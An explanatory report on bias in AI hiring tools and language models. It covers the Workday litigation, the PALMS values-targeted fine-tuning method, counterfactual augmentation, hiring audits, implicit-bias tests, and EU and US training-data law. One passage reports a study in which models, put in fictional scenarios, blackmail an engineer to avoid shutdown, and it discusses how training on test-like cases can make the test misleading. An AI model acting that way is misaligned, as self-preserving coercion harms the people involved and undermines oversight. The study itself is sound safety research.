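The applicants later asked for the results of Workday's own bias tests. In May 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could withhold its test data under attorney-client privilege, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. She also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood of the law firm Duane Morris describe the order in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* and advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias tests so that the results stay confidential.

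Following that advice may encourage companies to test their products honestly, since an unfavourable result will not automatically end up in court. But it also lets a company say publicly that it tests for bias without revealing what it found. The judge ruled that Workday's mention of its testing in a fact sheet did not oblige it to disclose the results. She did order Workday to produce documents about its own workforce, because it uses the same tools for its own hiring.

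### The June 2026 ruling

By then, other applicants had joined the case and added claims of sex discrimination and claims under California law. On 22 June 2026, Judge Lin rejected most of Workday's motion to dismiss the latest changes to the complaint. She held that California's anti-discrimination law can apply to applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly designs and operates its tools at its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood add in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday could be directly liable for its own part in the decisions, whether or not its customers are.

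The judge also allowed a disability claim based on proxies. The applicant who brought it has asthma and survived cancer, according to HR Dive. She alleges that the software can infer illness from medical leave or work patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (Claims Journal, 2026) gives employment gaps as another example of a proxy.

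Workday responded that its technology considers only job qualifications, not protected traits. This does not fully answer the claim, because an employment gap is part of a person's work history. If employers tended to reject people with gaps, a model trained on their decisions could learn to do the same without any record of disability. No one has yet proved that Workday's tools do this.

Judge Lin dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the applicants had not followed the correct procedure to add it, so she did not decide whether it had merit. In July, she refused to let Workday appeal immediately against a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under federal age discrimination law, as Law360 reported.

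### Three features, two companies and different data

Workday tried to break up the group claims in two filings on 10 November 2026, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). In one, Workday opposes proposed nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability, which it says would include millions of applicants. In the other, it asks the court to withdraw its preliminary approval for the age claim, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI assessed the overwhelming majority of them.

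The filings identify three features. Candidate Skills Match compares the skills in a résumé with those in a job advertisement and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants who might suit a new one. Workday says that two companies built the features, using different training data. Spotlight and Fetch came from HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024. Workday also says that each customer decides which features to switch on and how to configure them.

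This objection to treating "Workday's AI" as a single system is reasonable. Mistral's and Cohere's ranking models favoured different groups on the same résumés, so a test of one Workday feature, such as Spotlight, would not prove whether the other two, including Candidate Skills Match, had a disparity. A customer's settings could also change the result.

Workday also points out that the applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used at least one of the features and from nearly 500 that used none. This weakens any argument that an individual rejection must have come from the AI. But most job applications fail with or without AI, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether the features reduced older applicants' chances. Testing that would require selection rates by age, for comparable jobs, with the features on and off.

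Workday says that the applicants' expert gave no opinion on causation. It also says that the expert did not analyse age, because the data produced for the case does not include it. Proxies for age might help. In 2025, Judge Lin suggested that graduation years could often indicate which applicants were over 40. An auditor may need such information to detect age discrimination, although a model could also use it to discriminate.

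Judge Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027. As of early December 2026, no court had ruled on whether any of the three features discriminates.

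## PALMS and later work: small datasets written to change a model's behaviour

Hiring records and medical papers are by-products of other work, but a developer can also write a dataset specifically to make a model behave in a chosen way. *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (Solaiman and Dennison, 2021) describes an early method for doing this. Solaiman and Dennison developed it at OpenAI and tested it on pretrained versions of GPT-3, the company's language model at the time, that ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters.

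### How PALMS works

The method has seven steps:

1. Choose the topics. Solaiman and Dennison picked eight sensitive ones, including health, terrorism, and injustice and inequality.
2. Write down the wanted position on each topic. On injustice, for instance, the model should oppose harmful stereotypes about social groups.
3. Write questions. They wrote 80, of which 70 covered broad subjects such as history and science. The other ten covered subjects on which the model had done badly, such as what makes a person beautiful.
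4. Write answers that fit the positions. A professional writer produced answers of 40 to 340 words, using the researchers' outlines for the ten harder questions.
5. Fine-tune the model on the questions and answers.
6. Test it on new questions.
7. Add examples where it is still weak, and repeat. They did this once.

The finished dataset was about 120 kilobytes. OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021) puts GPT-3's training data at 570 gigabytes, which is nearly five million times as much.

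Each model answered 40 new questions three times. Three people rated every answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the desired position, without knowing which model had written it. The table shows the average ratings for the largest model.

| Topic | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Human characteristics and behaviour | 2.55 | 4.35 |
| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 |
| Political opinion | 2.38 | 3.58 |
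| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 |
| Abuse, violence and threats | 2.86 | 3.93 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 |

Larger models improved more. Control models fine-tuned on passages from books and Wikipedia improved less, so good writing alone doesn't explain the results. The largest model scored within one percentage point of the original on 12 of 18 tests of its other abilities.

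Only six of the 40 test questions resembled questions in the dataset, so the models had generalised from a few examples. Solaiman and Dennison suspect that the models drew on similar text from pretraining, and warn that the method may work less well for cultures that appear rarely in that text. If so, filtering web corpora limits what a small dataset can correct later.

The researchers also had each model describe people of different genders, races and religions, and recorded the most common descriptive word for each group. In the largest model, the top word for white people changed from "Supremacist" to "Canadians" after fine-tuning, and for Muslims from "Brotherhood" to "Heterosexual", which the researchers call a different bias. In the smallest model, the top word for Muslims changed from "Brotherhood" to "Terrorism". One word is a crude measure, but the results suggest that fine-tuning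 sometimes replaced an association instead of removing it. None of the tests involved a decision about a person, so they did not measure allocational harm.

### Who decides the wanted position

The ratings measure agreement with positions that Solaiman and Dennison chose. They based these positions largely on US and international human rights law, and acknowledge that this is one cultural perspective and that a single set of positions can marginalise minorities. Of the raters, 74% were white, 6% were Black and none was older than 54. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) argues that the values of the engineers, writers and evaluators all matter in this kind of work.

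Even a widely shared position, such as opposing injustice, leaves the writer of a dataset with many choices. When Solaiman and Dennison asked the fine-tuned model why prisons are full of Black and brown people, it gave poverty as the reason. That answer is compatible with opposing injustice, but they criticise it for leaving out racism in the justice system. Someone with different politics might prefer it unchanged.

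Outsiders cannot check most of these choices, because OpenAI kept the 70 broad questions and their answers private under its data policy. OpenAI left the exact choice of values to its customers, within the limits of its charter, and listed the question of who should be consulted as open.

### Counterfactual augmentation

A program can also write corrective data. In counterfactual augmentation, it copies sentences from the training data and swaps the words for one group with those for another. For example, it copies "he was a doctor" as "she was a doctor", and the model trains on both. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018) reports that this reduced gender bias by 66% in a system that works out whom a pronoun refers to, without lowering the system's overall score. Combining it with a correction to the word embeddings brought the reduction to 83%.

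Swapping could help where Steed and colleagues' rebalancing of biographies failed, because swapped copies attach every description to both pronouns.

But most programs swap words from a fixed list. Tokpo and Calders (2023), in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, point out that this can produce ungrammatical sentences and misses words that aren't on the list. Swapping words can also produce false statements. *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024) gives the example of a man who has hot flashes because of menopause, which a medical model should not learn.

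A language model can choose more natural replacements, but these may change more than the intended trait. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) uses a prompt that recommends replacing "young" with "senior" in a sentence about a young researcher, rather than with "wrinkled" or "geezer". The result reads well, but a senior researcher is usually higher in rank as well as older.

Natural wording also does not guarantee a fairer model. In *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025), a classifier's accuracy differed between genders by 7.2 percentage points. Training on sentences rewritten by a language model reduced the gap to 1.9 points, but simple pronoun swaps reduced it to 0.7.

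Augmentation also requires a value judgment, because it teaches the model that the swapped trait should make no difference. That is easy to defend when the task is assessing a job application, but sometimes wrong when it is making a diagnosis.

### Teaching actions and teaching reasons

Developers still write down the position they want a model to take and train it on examples, but they now do this on a much larger scale, and language models do much of the writing. Anthropic, for example, has a long document called a constitution that explains how its Claude models should act and why. Claude helps write training examples that follow it.

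*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several datasets of this kind, but it studied harmful actions by AI agents, not social bias. The tests put the model in a fictional situation where it could pursue its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of fine-tuning.

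| Additional training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar situations, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar situations, with good behaviour and the reasons for it | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples with reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour alone helped little, even though the examples closely resembled the test. Adding explanations of the model's values helped much more. The researchers obtained these explanations by giving Claude extra instructions, which may also have improved the answers in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the explanations.

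The advice dataset was the most efficient. Its examples look quite different from the test, because a person faces the dilemma and the model only offers guidance. The model trained on it also did best on a broader set of checks. The quality of the answers was essential. When the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

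Training on cases like the test can make the test misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such cases, almost never used blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, adds that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test.

Applying this lesson to social bias is a reasonable inference. Fine-tuning a model on questions in the format of a bias benchmark may raise its score on that benchmark without changing how it ranks job applicants.

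### An audit of 14 models as recruiters

Efforts to make models fairer may also push them past equal treatment. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 general-purpose models on real advertisements for about 6,000 entry-level US jobs. For each job, they invented four pairs of candidates. The two candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of white Americans. The researchers showed each model one candidate at a time and asked for a yes-or-no decision on a phone interview, known as a callback.

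race gap = callback rate for white names − callback rate for Black names

gender gap = callback rate for men − callback rate for women

The table shows eight of the models, with gaps in percentage points. "n.s." means that the gap was not statistically significant.

| Model | Release | Callback rate in the race test | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
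| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35 (n.s.) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | November 2024 | 52% | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 (n.s.) | +0.11 (n.s.) |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names by slightly more than the 1.6 points that an earlier field experiment found among large US employers. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names (seven after a correction for the number of tests) and four showed no significant gap. Twelve of the later models were also tested for gender, and ten favoured women while two showed no significant gap.

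Most of these gaps are small when expressed as impact ratios. For Llama 3.1 8B, the ratio for white names is about 0.93. The exception is Claude 3 Haiku, which called back roughly 22% of men and 28% of women, giving men a ratio of about 0.79, just below the US warning line. GPT-3.5-turbo rejected candidates with Black names about a quarter more often than those with white names, but its ratio for Black names is still 0.98 because it called back almost everyone.

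A model can respond to names and still show a gap near zero. GPT-5.4-mini gave the two candidates different answers in 1,775 of 24,024 pairs (7.4%), but the differences favoured each group about equally often. GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers in 5.8% of pairs. The audit had no control pairs with two names from the same group, so some of these differences may come from the general instability that Seshadri and colleagues found in résumé rankings.

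### Whether post-training caused the reversal

Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first overcorrected a bias from pretraining, then became more neutral as methods improved. OpenAI's three models in the table fit this account, but the audit does not establish it.

GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model from 2023, so the evidence for a change between generations depends on a single older model. The later models do not show a steady move towards neutrality. GLM-5.1, the newest of the 14, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names. Llama 3.3 shows no significant race gap, but it is both newer than Llama 3.1 8B and almost nine times its size.

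The researchers also did not test any model before its post-training, so they cannot separate the effect of post-training from that of changes in pretraining data, size or design. Newer models may have learned about the experiment, since many of the names come from a famous 2004 study of hiring discrimination.

Other evidence shows that post-training can have this kind of effect. Sentence-pair scores barely change during post-training, but the share of women in Olmo 3's stories about workers rose at each stage. Because the Allen Institute has published the model from each stage, researchers could run the paired résumés through every version and see at which stage a gap appears or reverses.

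### Why name swaps and selection rates can disagree

Gao and colleagues' name-swap test changes only the name on a résumé, while the selection rates in the Match Score comparison also depend on how the groups' résumés differ. Their results therefore do not necessarily conflict with that comparison, in which most general-purpose models had race ratios below 0.8.

Suppose that a model selects 70% of applicants who have done an internship and 30% of those who have not. In Group A, 70% have done one, compared with 30% in Group B:

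Group A: 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30% = 58%

Group B: 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 30% = 42%

The impact ratio is 42 ÷ 58 = 0.72, although changing the names would make no difference. Suppose the model is then given the names and adds three percentage points to Group B's chances. A name-swap test would show a preference for Group B, but the group's impact ratio would still be only 45 ÷ 58 = 0.78.

The Match Score study removed names, so its ratios reflect the rest of the résumé and the mix of jobs people applied for. Gao and colleagues criticise earlier research for using real résumés that differed in education and experience. The criticism is fair if the aim is to isolate the effect of a name, but identical résumés cannot show how a model treats those differences.

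An employer therefore needs both tests, as well as evidence that internships predict good work.

### New gender asymmetries

Models can also overcorrect outside hiring. In *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, Fulgu and Capraro (2024) gave three OpenAI models short sentences in the style of a schoolchild, with spelling mistakes, and asked them to imagine the writer's name, age and gender. The sentences came in 20 pairs, each with one sentence containing a feminine stereotype, such as ballet lessons, and one containing a masculine stereotype, such as football practice. Three of the pairs stated the writer's gender outright.

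The researchers coded girls as 1, boys as 0 and non-binary writers as 0.5, and measured how far the answers departed from the stereotype:

index = average of |stereotyped gender − gender the model gave|

| Model | Feminine stereotypes | Masculine stereotypes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.050 | 0.535 |
| GPT-4 | 0.043 | 0.312 |
| GPT-4o | 0.027 | 0.250 |

The models almost always attributed ballet to a girl, but they often attributed football to a girl too. GPT-3.5 chose a girl nine times out of ten for a child who had drawn a self-portrait as a boy. When the researchers asked about those nine answers, the model mentioned diversity in five. Most of these questions have no right answer, and a girl is a good guess for football. The bias lies in the asymmetry, because the models hardly ever chose a boy for ballet.

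In the second part of the study, GPT-4 rated its agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), that various acts would be acceptable to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Harassing a woman scored 1 in all 50 trials, while harassing a man averaged 3.34 and sacrificing one person 3.61. There was a similar gender gap for abuse, but no significant gap for torture. When the researchers asked the model to rank the acts directly, it made no distinction between male and female victims.

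"Abuse" and "harass" may suggest sexual violence more strongly when the victim is a woman, so the paired questions may not describe quite the same act. The last experiment reduces this problem by specifying kidnapping and physical violence. GPT-4 gave an average of 6.40 when a woman used violence against a man and 1.75 when a man used it against a woman.

Fulgu and Capraro attribute these patterns to post-training, partly because the gaps were largest for acts prominent in debates about gender equality. That is plausible, but they had no access to versions of the models from before post-training, so the cause is again an inference.

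### Stereotyped processing behind acceptable answers

Stereotypes can also affect how a model reaches an answer, even when the answer is acceptable. In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*), Lee and Lai (2025) tested five reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words into pairs of categories.

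In one version, the researchers told the model to link men with career and women with family, then asked it to classify a name such as "Steve". In another, they reversed the links. Because the prompt specified the answer, they counted the reasoning tokens the model used to reach it.

OpenAI's o3-mini used an average of 53% more tokens when the instructions went against the usual association. Three other models showed the same tendency in most of the ten tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the opposite for race and gender, using more tokens on the stereotyped associations. It often recognised the test, and its reasoning contained the test's initials 1,672 times.

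The longer reasoning may partly reflect unfamiliar pairings in general rather than prejudice, since all five models also used more tokens to link flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones. The refusals, almost all of which occurred in the race tests, are easier to interpret as a difference in behaviour. About 85% of o3-mini's refusals came when the instructions linked Black names with pleasant words and white names with unpleasant ones, while about 84% of Claude's came with the opposite instructions.

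Whether more reasoning reduces such associations is unclear. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a related test in which the model assigns words to one of two groups:

score = share of one set of words given to the stereotyped group + share of the opposite set given to the other group − 1

If a model assigns 80% of career words to a man and 70% of home words to a woman, the score is 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5, where zero is neutral. Reasoning lowered bias only in some cases.

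Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, found implicit bias in all ten models they tested. The bias was strongest about race and socioeconomic status, and reasoning did not significantly reduce it. Models with stronger associations were also more likely to make discriminatory choices in medical tasks, so acceptable answers to direct questions about race are weak evidence that a model will treat patients equally.

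## Legal duties for training data in the European Union and the United States

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish a hiring tool's impact ratios but does not regulate the tool's training data. Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act regulates the data used to develop any system that the Act classes as high-risk, though the Act sets no minimum impact ratio.

The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples of high-risk uses, including software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps decide who can get a loan. Some AI in regulated products is also high-risk, such as a safety component in robot-assisted surgery. Article 10 does not cover a general-purpose chatbot unless someone uses it for one of these purposes.

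### What Article 10 asks for

Article 10 covers training data, which the model learns from, validation data, which developers use to choose settings, and testing data, which they keep for a final check. The European Commission's *Article 10* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. Developers must manage all three kinds of data in a way that suits the system's purpose. Among other things, they must:

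- account for where the data came from and, for personal data, why it was originally collected
- manage labelling and cleaning
- set out what they assume the data measure
- look for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent and reduce them
- identify gaps in the data and decide how to fill them.

The duty to set out assumptions is useful for hiring tools because a developer that trains on past hiring decisions would have to explain why those decisions are evidence of who can do the job. Article 10 also specifically covers systems whose outputs influence their later inputs. For example, a model partly learns from its own scores if recruiters see them and the recruiters' decisions become next year's training labels.

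The text of Article 10 leaves unclear how far its duties extend to pretraining data. A company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model to rank applicants can examine its own records, but usually not the web pages used to train the original model. Few companies could comply if the duties covered those pages, but if they were excluded, the law would not cover the stage at which models learn most of their stereotypes. A company that only writes prompts might argue that it does not train a model, in which case Article 10 would cover only its testing data.

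Harmonised standards could settle such questions. These are official technical rules, and a company that follows them is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk AI, on quality management. The others are still in development.

### "Representative" and "free of errors" when the data is text

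Data must be "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used, and reflect the place and setting where it will operate.

A developer can compare each group's share of a table of loan applicants with its share of the population. It is less clear what to count in text, because a corpus can represent people as authors, as subjects or as speakers of a dialect. The medical corpus HC4 contains many descriptions of patients but no collection of their own accounts, so it might be representative of patients as subjects but not as authors. Equal numbers also do not guarantee equal results, since balancing the biographies by pronoun barely changed the gaps in the RoBERTa experiments.

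Testing data can be too small even when the proportions are right. Suppose that a group makes up 2% of applicants and the test set contains 2,000 applications. The group then has 40 applications, of which perhaps 20 come from qualified people. If the system picks out 16 of the 20, the true positive rate is 0.8, with a margin of error of:

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.18

The test could easily miss a gap of 10 percentage points. To detect it, a developer would need to make the group's share of the data larger than its share of applicants. This is defensible under Article 10, which requires the data to have suitable statistical properties, not simply to match the population.

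"Free of errors" is also ambiguous. A hospital note may accurately record a doctor's unfounded suspicion that a patient was exaggerating pain, yet be wrong as a label for how much pain the patient was in. In the experiment by Sap and colleagues, annotators rated the same tweets as less offensive when they knew the likely dialect, and nobody could say which set of labels contained the errors.

Article 10's requirements on representativeness and errors can conflict. A developer who removes non-standard spelling as an error may also remove a dialect. Because Article 10 ties both requirements to the system's intended purpose, the sensible reading is that an error is anything that makes the system worse at its task for the people it affects. On that reading, non-standard spelling would rarely count as an error, while a prejudiced label often would.

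### Sensitive data for finding bias

To compare results by ethnicity, a developer has to know or estimate people's ethnicity. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits by default the use of "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Age and gender are not among them, so a developer can test for bias against women or older people under the GDPR's ordinary rules.

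The original AI Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems, the companies that develop these systems, or have them developed, and supply them under their own name. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved this exception to a new Article 4a and widened it. Deployers of high-risk systems (the organisations that use them) can now rely on it, as can providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The regulation explains that bias can also arise from a deployer's actions or in systems outside the high-risk class, such as tools that assess applications for public permits.

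The exception comes with strict conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
- The company restricts reuse and protects the data, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the company documents it.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
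- Its records explain why it needed the data.

The first condition affects the choice of test. A developer would struggle to justify using real applicants' ethnicity in a name-swap test, because it can run that test with invented résumés. It has a stronger reason to use sensitive data when measuring how a model's selection rates differ between real groups, because invented résumés cannot show those differences.

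Some of the conditions could make bias harder to find. Read strictly, the ban on access by other parties would keep out an independent auditor, who would have to rely on the company's counts. Deleting the data protects people from its misuse, but the bias may return when the company retrains the model, and it would then have to collect the data again.

The case for such limits is that a list of applicants' religions or illnesses is dangerous if it leaks or someone uses it for another purpose. In a joint opinion in January 2026, summarised by the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities accepted the wider exception in principle but recommended a clearly defined scope and strong safeguards. The final text keeps the strict necessity requirement and states that the wider exception creates no duty to look for bias, so a company outside the high-risk rules can still avoid the problem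 by not collecting such data.

### The public summary of training content

Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content used for training, regardless of how the models are used. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form providers must fill in.

The form covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning. Providers describe the languages and types of content, name the large public datasets they used, and say whether they used licensed data, users' data or text generated by other models. For web pages they collected themselves, they list the top 10% of domain names, ranked by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

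The form does little to achieve one of its stated aims, which is to help companies that build on a model assess the diversity of its data and protect people from discrimination. It covers the demographic characteristics of the overall training data only where that information is readily available, relevant and practicable to provide. It does not cover bias tests, label quality or the share of each source. The middle size range for text runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens, so HC4 would fall in the same range as Olmo 3's pretraining data, which is about 66 times as large.

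The most serious omission from the summary is filtering. Providers must describe in general terms how they remove illegal content, including any use of keyword lists. But the European Commission excludes "data selection practices" from the summary, such as those meant to make a model more capable. A provider could therefore use a quality classifier that discards most African American English without disclosing the classifier there. The Act requires many providers to describe their filtering and bias-detection methods in technical documentation for the EU's AI Office, but the public has no right to see it.

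The Commission set these limits because the exact mix of data and how a company curates it are trade secrets. That is a reasonable concern about publishing those details in full, but a weaker reason for leaving out dialect test results, which would reveal little about how to copy the model.

### What published summaries contain

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only four labelled summaries in January 2026, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. They scored each one on up to 242 points, such as whether an answer was clear and complete.

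Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss AI Initiative, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Phi-4's document scored 33% and 25%. Its answer to a question about the use of public data was that Microsoft follows all laws on personal information. Blankvoort and colleagues were unsure whether Microsoft meant the document to satisfy the law. The scores measure how well a provider completed the form, so a provider with badly biased data could still get an A by describing its sources clearly.

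The summary for Bielik, a Polish model, is more informative about whose language the model learned. In an optional field, its makers mention Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, two regional languages of Poland. But they describe Bielik as a fine-tuned version of a model from the French company Mistral, and Blankvoort and colleagues found no summary from Mistral. Readers could therefore learn about the data added in fine-tuning, but not about the much larger body of text used to train the Mistral model.

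More summaries appeared by August 2026, when the EU could begin to enforce the duty. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which followed in September, states that its disclosures about the types and quantities of data also apply to all later releases of the model. The Commission's rules allow one summary to cover several models only if the content would be identical for each, and require an update when new training data changes that content.

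### The European timetable in December 2026

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed them because the standards and national authorities were not ready. These are the dates that matter for training data:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duty to publish a training summary for new general-purpose models |
| 27 July 2026 | Wider exception for using sensitive data to find bias |
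| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for summaries of models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 10 for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 10 for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

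Providers who break the summary rule face fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 10 does not yet bind anyone. It will apply to hiring tools from December 2027, but tools already on the market by then will be exempt until their design changes significantly, unless they are intended for public authorities. The regulation does not specify whether retraining on new records counts as a significant design change. If it does not, a vendor could keep updating an old tool with biased data without having to comply with Article 10.

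### California's disclosure law

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of publicly available generative AI systems to post a summary of their training data. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), the summary must be "high-level" and address twelve topics. Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) lists several, including the data's sources, when it was collected, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information.

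None of the twelve topics is bias or the representation of different groups, but one is whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why. A developer that used a word blocklist to remove pages would have to mention this in some form, though a single vague sentence might be enough. This gives California's requirements a small advantage over the EU's template.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law. It argues that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025) and that forced disclosure would destroy trade secrets. It also relies on constitutional protections for speech, property and due process. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports the law, arguing that a few large companies control information about systems that shape public debate, and that people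 need some of that information to make informed choices.

In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law. According to Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator*, the judge found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and did not declare the law constitutional. A federal appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reports that the court had not published a decision by 28 November, so the law remained enforceable.

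### Colorado's retreat from a duty to prevent discrimination

Colorado came closest to a general American rule against biased AI. Its 2024 AI Act would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. In May 2026, before those duties took effect, the state replaced it with SB 26-189. The new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and the requirement for impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026).

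Colorado's new AI law mostly requires transparency. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), it sets rules on documentation and consumer rights when automated tools "materially influence" consequential decisions, such as hiring. Supporters of the change feared that the old law would overregulate AI. But while an applicant can learn from a notice that a tool played a part in the decision, she can't learn from it whether the tool rejects her group more often, and the new law does not require the company to find out.

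SB 26-189 is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but the state may not be able to enforce it then because xAI has challenged Colorado's law too, and a court has paused enforcement. LawFuel, a legal news site, reports that xAI has 28 days after the state finalises its detailed rules to ask for an injunction, and that the pause lasts until 14 days after the court rules on that request. If the state finished its rules on 1 January, xAI could file as late as 29 January. Ordinary discrimination law, the basis of Mobley's case against Workday, still applies.

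### The federal rules on "unbiased AI"

The US federal government has instead set conditions on the models it buys. In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which told agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that its developer should not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

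The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to exclude. One of its examples is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings, when it generated images.

The White House budget office turned the principles into purchasing rules in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their procedures. Vendors must supply basic documentation, such as a description of the model and its acceptable uses, and give users a way to report answers that break the principles. The order lets vendors comply partly by disclosing the instructions or evaluations behind a model's judgments. It does not require them to publish their training data or test whether a model treats job applicants equally. If a vendor breaks the terms and fails to correct the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

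### Two ideas of bias

Article 10 and Colorado's original law treat bias mainly as unequal treatment or outcomes for protected groups. The federal order treats it as ideological slant in a model's answers. California's law requires only disclosure and does not specify what counts as bias.

A system can pass one test and fail the other. A résumé ranker that never expresses a political opinion can still reject qualified women more often than qualified men, and a chatbot that favours one party's tax policy may rank applicants fairly.

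The case for focusing on groups is that the harm is concrete, though only someone with the full results can see it, and that it can be measured, for example by the true positive rate. But these measures can conflict. A developer under pressure to equalise one may worsen another or produce a model that favours the other group, as most of the later models in the audit by Gao and colleagues did.

The case for focusing on ideology is that a government should not use public money to spread contested opinions that citizens cannot recognise as someone's choice. PALMS supports this concern because it moved GPT-3 towards positions that two researchers had chosen. Fulgu and Capraro's finding that GPT-4 applied different standards to violence against men and violence against women also supports it.

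But neutrality is hard to measure because people disagree about which statements are facts and which are ideology. The order also singles out one ideology, so a vendor may worry more about offending the administration than about slant in other directions.

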